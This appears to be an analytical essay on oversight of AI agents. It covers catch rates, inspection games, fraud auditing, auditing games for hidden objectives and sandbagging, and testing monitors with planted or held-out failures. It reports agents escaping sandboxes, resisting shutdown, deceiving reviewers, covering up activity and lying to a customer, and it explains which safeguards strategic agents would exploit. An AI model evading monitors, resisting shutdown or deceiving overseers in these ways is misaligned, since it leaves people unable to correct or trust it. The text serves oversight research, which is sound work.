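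An agent can do this without being hostile. Anthropic reports that its stronger models make fewer mistakes but more readily reach goals in ways its engineers did not expect, often by getting around a restriction that "nobody thought to write down". For example, Claude models have left a sandbox to complete a task. A limit that held for years against ordinary software faults may therefore be weaker than its record suggests.

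Least privilege still helps. In the same calculation, reducing the company's 50 routes to five lowers the chance of a usable gap from 40% to 5%. Using components that attackers have already tried hard to break also helps. Across Anthropic's products, the standard isolation software held, while the parts Anthropic built itself failed. That record runs only to the spring of 2026, and standard components may not stay so dependable. Bengio and colleagues report that new AI capabilities have raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Defenders can use the same capabilities to find gaps, but this helps only if they install the fixes before an agent finds those gaps.

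Strict isolation can also make an agent harder to watch. Some of Anthropic's business customers found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine that confined Claude Cowork. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but the company admits this is not the same as live monitoring. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control lags behind AI's capabilities, and that nobody can contain what they can't see. An agent probing its limits will usually fail many times before it succeeds, so a company that records and investigates refused requests has a chance to act before it does.

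## Strategic failures: when the agent adapts to the oversight

Once an agent's choices depend on the oversight it expects, a company learns very little from its average catch rate, because failures move to wherever the catch rate is lowest. This can happen even when the agent has no plan to deceive anyone, since an agent that tries another route when one is blocked will also tend to end up at the weakest safeguard.

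### Average and worst-case catch rates

Suppose an agent can send data out of a company by email or through a file-sharing service. The company's safeguards catch 99% of improper transfers by email and 20% of those through file sharing. If s is the share of improper transfers that go through file sharing, the overall catch rate is

0.99(1 − s) + 0.20s = 0.99 − 0.79s

| Kind of failure | Share through file sharing | Catch rate |
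|---|---|---|
| Accidents, mostly by email | 10% | 91% |
| Accidents, evenly split | 50% | 60% |
| Strategic, always through the weaker channel | 100% | 20% |

The safeguards are the same in every row. Improving the email check from 99% to 99.9% would not help the company catch more of the strategic agent's transfers, while improving the file-sharing check from 20% to 60% would triple the number it catches.

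The company can miss the problem if it records only how many failures it catches. If the agent makes 100 improper transfers through file sharing, the company catches 20. Staff who still believe they catch 91% would conclude that there had been about 22 transfers in total. They might notice the change if the company also records where it catches failures, because about 98% of the transfers it caught were emails when the failures were accidents, and now none are.

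Suppose the company could reassign reviewers so that it caught 70% of improper transfers in each channel. It would then catch 70% of accidents instead of 91%, but 70% of strategic failures instead of 20%. If all failures do equal harm, this arrangement is better when more than about 30% of them are strategic.

Past accidents reveal little about the worst case, so adversarial evaluations are also needed. In these, testers look for what the safeguards miss, to estimate how well oversight would work if an agent tried to defeat it.

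### Random and Byzantine faults

Computer scientists make a similar distinction between ordinary faults and the worst possible ones. When several computers have to agree on something, such as an account balance, a crashed computer is fairly easy to deal with because it sends nothing. A computer with a Byzantine fault may send anything, including different messages to different recipients.

The name comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease. They imagined generals around a city who must agree by messenger on whether to attack, although some may be traitors. The loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if there are at least 3f + 1 generals in total, where f is the number of traitors.

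Three generals are too few to cope with one traitor. Suppose a commander sends an order to two lieutenants, Anna and Ben, who then tell each other what they received. Loyal lieutenants must act alike, and they must obey a loyal commander. Anna receives the order to attack, but Ben reports an order to retreat. Either Ben is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and Anna can't tell which. She has to attack in case the commander is loyal. But if Ben is loyal, he is in the same position and has to retreat. A traitorous commander can therefore split them. With a third lieutenant, each can follow the majority of three orders, the one received from the commander and the two reported by the other lieutenants, and one traitor can no longer divide the others.

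| What a faulty computer does | Computers needed to tolerate f faults | f = 1 | f = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | f + 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Sends everyone the same wrong answer | 2f + 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Sends different answers to different recipients | 3f + 1 | 4 | 7 |

Lamport and his co-authors also showed that three generals can cope with one traitor among them if every message carries a signature that nobody can forge. The traitor then cannot misreport what another general wrote. For AI agents, the nearest equivalent is a record of tool calls that the harness writes and the agent cannot edit. An agent might give a user one account of its work and a reviewer another, but the user and the reviewer can both check what they were told against the same record.

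The formula concerns agreement among participants and doesn't determine how many monitors to use. It helps only if someone can put a limit on f, which is hard when all the agents run on the same model and share its faults.

### The inspection game

Extra participants make bad behaviour easier to withstand. Inspections are also meant to discourage it, and game theorists have worked out how often an inspector has to check.

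Suppose a violator gains G if nobody notices and loses L if caught, both compared with following the rules. If the chance of being caught is q, the expected gain from a violation is

(1 − q)G − qL

This is zero or negative when

q ≥ G / (G + L)

A train passenger who skips a $3 fare risks a $60 fine. A passenger who gets caught has still saved the fare, so G is $3 and L is $57. If the chance of being caught is 5%, skipping the fare saves nothing on average. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) gives the same threshold more simply as the gain divided by the penalty.

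The model in *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) includes the chance that an inspection catches the violator. If ticket inspectors recognise only half of the invalid tickets they see, they have to check 10% of passengers to reach the 5% threshold. If they recognise fewer than 5% of them, even checking everyone is not enough.

The inspector also makes choices. If all passengers paid, checking tickets would waste money, but if nobody checked, passengers would stop paying. The only stable outcome is for both sides to act at random, each at a rate that depends on the other side's payoffs. If a check costs the railway $2 and catching a fare dodger is worth $100 to it, fare dodging settles at 2%. Doubling the fine leaves it at 2%, because the railway responds by checking half as often.

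An inspector who can commit to a schedule in advance does better. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector with a limited number of inspections to spread over a longer period. If the inspector commits to the right random schedule, the other side follows the rules for as long as any inspections remain. With one inspection in ten days, and a penalty as large as the gain from breaking the rules, the inspector should inspect on the first day with probability 1 in 11. The probability rises each day the inspection remains unused, reaching 1 in 3 on the ninth.

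After that one inspection, nothing discourages a violation. A company that audits its agents every Monday has the same problem for the rest of the week if the agents can tell that the audit is over. It should hold some of its reviews at times the agents cannot predict.

### Why deterrence may not work on an AI agent

All of this assumes that the violator has something to lose. If L is 99 times G, a 1% chance of being caught is enough to remove the incentive. If L equals G, the chance has to be 50%, and if L is zero, it has to be 100%.

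It is unclear what L is for an AI agent. A dishonest employee who is caught may lose a job, a reputation or their freedom. An agent's run ends whether or not anyone catches it, and the next run usually starts without any memory of the last. A developer may retrain or withdraw the model, but nobody knows whether that prospect affects an agent's choices as the prospect of dismissal affects an employee's. In tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so they may act as if being stopped were a loss, at least while they have a task to finish, but this tendency is a weak basis for a safeguard.

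The agent must also believe the penalty is real. In the Mythos 5 incident, the agent repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. An agent that believes this has no reason to expect consequences, however often its developer checks.

A company should therefore rely mainly on detection rather than deterrence, which makes infrequent checks much less useful. A 5% chance of being caught could keep nearly every calculating passenger honest, but if it doesn't deter an agent, 95% of the agent's violations go unnoticed.

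Catching one violation can be more useful with AI than with people, though, because copies of the same model are likely to behave alike, so a company that catches one can stop or correct them all. As with audit sampling, even a low rate of checking will probably catch at least one of many violations, but this helps little if the first violation does the damage. Retraining is also risky, because a model penalised for the violations its developer catches may learn to avoid only those kinds of violation instead of learning to follow the rules.

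### Error and fraud in human audits

Auditors have long dealt with a human version of this problem. A bookkeeper who types the wrong figure leaves it in the accounts for anyone to find, while one who steals usually tries to hide the theft. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose rules auditors use in more than 130 jurisdictions, therefore has a separate standard for fraud. The latest version applies to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

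IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025) distinguishes fraud from error by whether the action was intentional. It acknowledges that auditors are more likely to miss fraud than error, and that procedures that work well for finding errors may not work for fraud. This is the closest auditing comes to directly answering whether oversight designed for one kind of failure also catches another.

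The standard requires auditors to do several things that would make little sense if mistakes were the only concern. They must vary their procedures unpredictably, including what they check and when. In every audit, they must also treat managers overriding controls as a risk, however trustworthy the managers seem, and test accounting entries for signs of it. This is a special concern because managers can alter the records that auditors rely on. If auditors find fraud that suggests collusion, they must reconsider the evidence they had already accepted.

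An AI agent is more like a manager than a clerk in that it writes many of the summaries, notes and reports that its reviewers read. A company that catches an agent in even one deception should recheck the runs of the same model that reviewers had already cleared.

### How fraud comes to light

The revised standard also requires auditors to understand how a company handles whistleblowers, according to IAASB's summary of the changes, *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025). This makes sense because tips expose more frauds than audits do. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) of cases its members investigated, covers 2,402 frauds by people against their own organisations. Tips exposed 43% of them, internal audits 15%, automated transaction monitoring 3%, and external audits 2%. The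 typical fraud had gone on for 12 months, and only 11% involved no attempt at concealment.

These figures are shares of discovered frauds, so they aren't catch rates. Each examiner described the largest case they had recently investigated, and the survey included only completed cases with a known perpetrator. External auditors also look for misstatements large enough to matter to the accounts as a whole, and the survey's median loss of $104,000 is below that threshold at many companies. Thefts that audits deterred don't appear in the survey either. The 2% suggests that people close to a fraud often notice things that scheduled checks miss, but it doesn't show that external audits are useless.

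Undiscovered fraud is harder to measure. ACFE's examiners estimate that organisations lose 5% of their revenue to fraud each year. ACFE's *The Impact of Fraud at U.S. Public Companies Benchmarking Report* (2025) gives an estimate of 2.5% for a typical company, with known losses of just over 1%. If both of that report's figures are right, more than half of the losses go unnoticed, but the 2.5% is an opinion rather than a measurement.

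Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales published a better method in 2023. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its former clients had to find new auditors and came under unusual scrutiny. The researchers compared the frauds that then emerged at these companies with those at others, and estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. This estimate assumes that Andersen's clients were no more prone to fraud than other companies. The true share could be lower, because even the extra scrutiny presumably missed some frauds.

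A company can use the same idea on its agents. Suppose ordinary review finds problems in four of every 1,000 runs, and a much more intensive review of a random sample finds them in 12 of every 1,000. Ordinary review then catches at most about a third of the problems. This method works for fairly common failures, but it leaves out failures that the intensive review cannot detect.

Tips have already mattered in AI incidents. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI did, and OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own transcripts. In ACFE's survey, about a third of tips came from customers and vendors. AI companies should make it easy for outsiders to report strange behaviour by an agent, and have someone read the reports.

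It is less clear whether agents would report one another. AISI found that an agent in its July tests left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and that later agents used material it left behind. This is one case, but it is a reason not to count on agents to report one another.

### How far current agents fail strategically

AISI's findings, published in August 2026, contain some of the clearest public evidence of strategic behaviour. Of the 19 unsanctioned actions AISI counted, 17 came from Claude Mythos 5, in nine of that model's 43 runs. The other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one long sequence of activity by a single agent, so they are not independent pieces of evidence.

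In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and misled the people who had to approve it. When someone challenged the code, the agent changed its earlier activity to look harmless. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

The cover-up depended on human oversight, so the failure was at least partly strategic. However, the agent was adapting to the project's reviewers, who stood between it and its goal. That is different from adapting to the evaluators testing it. AISI also doesn't yet know when the agent understood that its actions were real.

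Experts disagree about how much to read into this. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) examines the prompt that AISI used and concludes that the models found loopholes in the rules without breaking them. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist quoted in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), takes a similar view: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She worries more about people who deliberately give capable agents the means to do harm.

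Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Stokel-Walker that the behaviour should be taken extremely seriously. Similar incidents have involved models from several developers, all with strong commercial reasons to prevent them. He takes this as a sign that the problem is hard to fix, although he thinks the science is too immature to show whether it is inevitable. AISI's report was at least the fourth such disclosure in a month, according to *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026).

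According to AISI, nobody had told the agents not to mislead people, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the intended limits. But some agents went beyond those limits even when they had everything they needed to stay within them. Clearer rules would probably have prevented some of the behaviour, but they can't be relied on to prevent all of it.

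The agent's persistence affects the catch rate more than its motive does. An agent that keeps looking for loopholes will find the weakest safeguard, whether or not it counts as deceptive. AISI's general security monitoring still detected the activity, although it was not built to watch these tests.

### Incoherent or systematic errors

A few incidents can't show whether strategic failures will become more common as models improve. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approached this by asking whether models make the same mistakes each time or different ones. They split a model's error into two parts:

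error = bias² + variance

Bias is the difference between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. The researchers use "incoherence" to mean the share of error that comes from variance.

| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13, 13, 13, 13 | 13 | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| 10, 14, 10, 14 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
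| 7, 13, 7, 13 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 100% |

A model that consistently pursued the wrong goal would resemble the first row. One that was simply a mess would resemble the last.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, coding tasks and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became, even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Model size had a mixed effect. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy.

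The researchers also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward a goal. Making these models larger reduced bias faster than variance, so they learned the goal before they could pursue it reliably.

On this evidence, Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI on hard tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. That would be good news for ordinary oversight, because accidents aren't aimed at the weakest safeguard, so average catch rates would remain useful. Averaging several attempts also reduces variance, but it can't undo an action the agent has already taken, such as sending an email.

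The same paper gives the best argument for the opposite view. Its main tasks had clear right answers, and the researchers believe that little of the error came from training the models toward the wrong objective. They worry that systematic error will come to dominate when developers do reward the wrong thing. A more capable model makes fewer random mistakes and pursues the flawed objective more accurately. Reward hacking and deceiving people to finish a badly specified test both fit this description.

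The measure can also count flexibility as incoherence. An agent that tries a different way around an obstacle in each run produces varied results, even if its aim never changes. This matters little for exam questions but a great deal for agents with many possible actions.

The models in the study date from 2025, and later evidence is mixed. Agents still lose instructions and misread their situation. But in the vending machine simulation, early models became confused and broke down, while Claude Opus 4.6 made a profit partly by lying to a customer about a refund. Failures therefore seem more likely to be systematic when agents are under strong pressure to reach a measurable goal, and more likely to be accidental in long, messy tasks where nothing rewards a shortcut.

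Most agent failures are probably still accidents, but even rare strategic failures can affect how a company should divide its effort. In the example with two channels, if each strategic failure does ten times as much harm as an accident, protecting both channels equally becomes the better choice once about 4% of failures are strategic.

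## What tests with planted failures can show

A company can't wait for real failures to test its safeguards, especially if the failures are rare. The usual alternative is fault injection, which means planting failures and counting how many the safeguards catch. An engineer might make a tool return a wrong price, delete a standing instruction from a summary, or insert a bad payment into a transcript. In red-teaming, people or AI models try to provoke failures instead of inserting them. In the summer of 2026, for example, Anthropic ran simulations meant to bring out harmful behaviour in models from six developers (Anthropic, 2026).

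Suppose a company plants 50 bad runs among an agent's real ones, and reviewers find 40 of them along with 12 real failures. If the reviewers find real failures at the same 80% rate, there were 15 and they missed three. If they find real failures at half that rate, there were 30 and they missed 18. The reviewers find 40 of the 50 planted runs in both cases, so the company needs some other reason to believe that this result predicts how well they find real failures.

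Experiments with agent monitors give little reason to assume that a monitor that catches planted failures will also catch real ones. After Yang and colleagues trained a small monitor on insecure code, it stopped missing insecure code but missed most specification gaming. Dubey's monitor did poorly on failures that nobody had planted. The best evidence that planted failures can stand in for real ones comes from software testing.

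### The coupling effect

A tool can check a program's tests by making thousands of copies of the program, each with one small change, such as a deleted line or a "less than" sign turned into "greater than". Programmers call these copies mutants and count how many the tests detect. Real bugs are often more complicated, so the method relies on the coupling effect, the hypothesis that tests sensitive enough to detect simple bugs will also detect complex ones.

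*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) examined 357 real bugs from five open-source Java programs. For each bug, the developers had written at least one test that exposed it. The researchers ran the developers' tests with and without that test. If adding it also caught more mutants, which are deliberately planted bugs, they counted the real bug as coupled to the mutants. They found this coupling for 262 of the bugs, or 73%.

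Some of that success arises because a new test that runs previously untested code will usually detect more mutants, whatever the real bug was. New tests detected more mutants in 94% of cases when they reached new code, compared with 59% when they didn't. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023) found a strongly coupled mutant for about half of another 144 real bugs.

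Just and colleagues examined the 95 bugs that were not coupled. Better mutants could have represented 32 of them, such as a bug in which the program looked for the first dot in a name instead of the last. No obvious kind of small change could have represented the other 63. In 37 of those, the algorithm was wrong, and the developers had to modify or rewrite it. These algorithm bugs matter for agents because most of the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined also began with a faulty plan or faulty instructions.

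The 73% may also be too high for bugs in general. All 357 bugs in the sample were ones that somebody had noticed, fixed and reproduced with an automated test. Bugs that nobody has found may well resemble mutants less.

A program bug is an imperfect model for an agent's choice. Most bugs sit in one place in the code and give the same wrong result for the same input, whether or not anyone is testing. An agent's choice depends on the whole conversation, partly on chance, and possibly on whether the situation looks like a test. A mutation tool can also work through every operator and line in a program, but there is no comparable list of the small changes that would turn a good decision into a bad one. An agent monitor could therefore catch every simple planted failure and still miss a more complicated one.

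Planted failures can also be too hard to detect. Andrews (2005) found that machine-made bugs, called mutants, were similar to real bugs, while bugs planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. A red team that works hard to fool a monitor may likewise make it look worse than it would be against ordinary accidents.

### Auditing games

In ordinary fault injection, the people who build a safeguard often know what the testers will plant. An auditing game removes that advantage because one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw and another has to find it without being told what it is.

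In a game that Anthropic researchers published in 2025, four human teams looked for a reward-hacking objective that a model's trainers had given it and taught it to conceal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found it. Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, and none could play again once they knew the answer.

Researchers can run AI auditors on the same auditing game as often as they like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an AI agent investigating the same model found the objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its early guesses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Just four independent attempts would include at least one success 43% of the time, so the agents probably made the same mistakes as one another, or the pooling step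 discarded some correct answers. The 13% and 42% rates may both be too high, because Anthropic developed its agents on the same game it used to test them.

Anthropic found that tools for examining the model's internal workings and for searching its training data were key to winning. A company that rents a model from another developer usually has neither kind of tool.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested a shortened version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's own work and included two harmless ones for comparison. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human reviewer, given two hours to judge the models, classified all five correctly.

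The automated auditor's report and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had flagged individual transcripts that incriminated the other two, but averaging the scores over thousands of conversations hid this evidence. The human found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Averages are therefore a poor way to find rare failures, even when the monitor recognises each one.

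These saboteurs made no attempt to hide. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game at AISI, in which two of five models had learned to conceal their abilities during tests. At first, the blind team classified only one model correctly. It missed one of the two concealing models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones, which the other team had given odd but innocent habits. After it was allowed to train the models itself, it classified two correctly. Five models are too few to establish a catch rate, but false alarms are clearly a serious problem when auditors don't know what they are looking for.

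Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. An AI auditor investigated each model and submitted ten guesses. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best additional tool, which had another model write many snippets of text for the audited model to continue.

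These averages hide large differences between behaviours. The table shows how often the auditor found two of the behaviours, with chat alone and with chat plus summaries of ready-made test conversations.

| Hidden behaviour | Chat alone | With test conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds information that could harm animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |
| Agrees with users even when they are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |

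The extra material helped with one behaviour but distracted the auditor from the other. For the models that were hardest to audit, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

Blind search can therefore find failures that nobody has described to the auditor, which a fixed list of rules cannot do. But these games are in some ways easier than searching for a novel failure. The auditors know that someone may have planted a flaw, the flaw is one that someone could think of, and they can check their guesses against an answer key. Sheshadri and colleagues add that narrow training of this kind may leave traces that make planted flaws easier to find than naturally occurring ones. Auditors in these games also look for lasting tendencies in a model, so they might never see an accident that depends on one customer's unusual data.

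### How much clean testing can prove

Even a perfectly realistic test may be too short to reveal rare failures. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its average time between failures would be about 10 billion hours, so testing 10,000 copies around the clock would take 114 years on average to produce one failure.

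Fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the drop in failure rate doesn't solve the problem. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, repairs had lowered the failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 repairs, but testers would need about 340,000 years to encounter the last of the 23 bugs.

Few agents need to be that reliable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give a formula that also applies to more modest goals. If a system has run for a time t₀ without failing, and nothing else is known about its reliability, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is

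t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The chance of another failure-free period as long as the one so far is therefore only 50%. The same reasoning roughly applies to task counts. A travel-booking agent that has handled 2,000 bookings without a failure has a 50% chance of handling another 2,000 without one, and a 4% chance of handling another 48,000. Good evidence from elsewhere, such as experience with very similar agents, would raise these figures. The rule of three leads to a similar conclusion.

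Testing also tends to find the most frequent faults first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can introduce a new fault, so the repaired system must again run for a long time without failing before people can be confident in it. A company that replaces its agent's model every few months has the same problem, because much of the agent's record of running without failures comes from the old model.

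### Forecasting from near misses

A test can reveal more if it measures how close each run came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this by estimating the probability that a model responds to a given request with some unwanted behaviour. A request that leads to the behaviour once in 10,000 attempts would almost certainly pass an ordinary test, but its estimated probability still provides information about the risk.

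The researchers convert each probability into a score, −log(−log p), and rank the requests by it. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values, the highest scores should often follow a simple pattern:

log(share of requests with a score above s) = a × s + b

They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to estimate the risk from requests too rare to have appeared.

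Suppose that one request in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of causing the failure, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-1,000 (10⁻³) chance. The exponent halves from −6 to −3 when the requests become ten times rarer, and on the straight line it halves again each time they become another ten times rarer.

| How rare the request is | Chance that it causes the failure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
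| 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁶, or 0.0001% | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻³, or 0.1% | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻¹·⁵, or about 3% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁰·⁷⁵, or about 18% | Forecast |

A company with 100,000 requests should then expect about one to have at least an 18% chance of causing the failure, even if it saw no failures when it tested 1,000.

Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000. In forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information, they came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. The method also worked fairly well for multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, although a model's answers may differ from what it does as an agent. They never forecast for more than 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested.

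Measuring small probabilities normally takes many attempts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number with importance sampling. The method alters the model's internal activations to make harmful outputs more common, then gives each harmful output less weight the more the alteration raised its probability. If 50 of 500 outputs are harmful and the alteration made each of them 1,000 times more likely, the estimated probability for the original model is 50/500 × 1/1,000, or one in 10,000. In the paper's tests, the method matched ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer outputs.

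The forecast depends on the tail of the risk distribution being smooth, so that the worst requests in real use are somewhat more extreme versions of the worst ones in the test. Littlewood and Strigini argue that nobody can assume such continuity for ordinary software, because it fails on specific combinations of events rather than gradually under stress. Language models may suit the method better because their probabilities can change gradually, and the accuracy of the forecasts supports this. But Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no intention of fooling the model, could change the risk by several orders of magnitude.

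In one Anthropic cybersecurity test, the fictional target shared a real company's name, which illustrates how a tail can have a sudden jump. However many tests Anthropic ran with other names, they could have shown almost no risk of attacking a real company, and their ten highest scores would not have revealed the problem. An agent that misbehaves only when it believes nobody is testing it would produce a similar jump.

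### Holding out whole classes of failure

Developers commonly test a monitor on examples they didn't use to build it. But if they choose those examples at random, they have usually seen other examples of every kind of failure in the test, so the result measures how well the monitor catches new cases of familiar failures.

A better test holds out whole classes of failure. A separate team collects several classes and shows the monitor's designers only some of them. The designers finish the monitor and set its alarm threshold before anyone tests it on the rest. The test should also include healthy runs, some of them unusual, because a monitor that flags everything strange would otherwise appear to work well. The company then reports the catch rate for each class, along with the false alarm rate.

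Suppose a company is choosing between two monitors for its purchasing agent. Both wrongly flag 2% of healthy runs. The table shows the share of planted failures each flags.

| Class of failure | Shown to the designers? | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost instruction | Yes | 96% | 80% |
| Repeated loop | Yes | 90% | 82% |
| False report of success | Yes | 90% | 78% |
| Leaked data | No | 60% | 64% |
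| Gamed performance target | No | 10% | 56% |

Monitor A flags an average of 92% of failures in the classes its designers knew, and monitor B flags 80%, so an ordinary test would favour A. In the held-out classes, A flags an average of 35% and B flags 60%. Suppose the held-out classes are typical of unfamiliar failures, and x is the share of real failures that are unfamiliar. Then A flags 92 − 57x percent of all failures and B flags 80 − 20x percent, so B is better once x exceeds about 32%. The company might choose B even at a lower share if unfamiliar failures tend to do more harm, or it might run both.

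The number of held-out classes matters more than the number of runs in each. Planting 5,000 leaks instead of 50 would give a very precise catch rate for leaks but reveal nothing about other failures. Littlewood and Strigini use a formula for judging software development methods that fits this case as well. After n successes in n attempts, with no other evidence, the expected chance of success on the next attempt is

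(n + 1) / (n + 2)

A monitor that did well on two out of two held-out classes of failure would have a 75% chance of doing well on a third, and one that did well on ten out of ten would have a 92% chance on an eleventh. Even these estimates assume that future failures resemble the ones the testers chose, and testers can't plant a failure that nobody has thought of.

Sheshadri and colleagues came close to this design. They developed their tools on six of the 14 behaviours and kept the other eight for the final evaluation. They also reported results for each behaviour, although their overall success rates combine both groups.

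Keeping a class of failures secret is difficult. A general-purpose model used as a monitor may have been trained on descriptions of the held-out failure, even if the designers never mentioned it. The held-out class can also be so similar to a known one that catching it is little evidence that the monitor would catch unfamiliar failures. For example, an instruction lost from a summary is much like one lost from a saved note. Each class can serve as a blind test only once, because the designers know about that kind of failure once they have seen the results.
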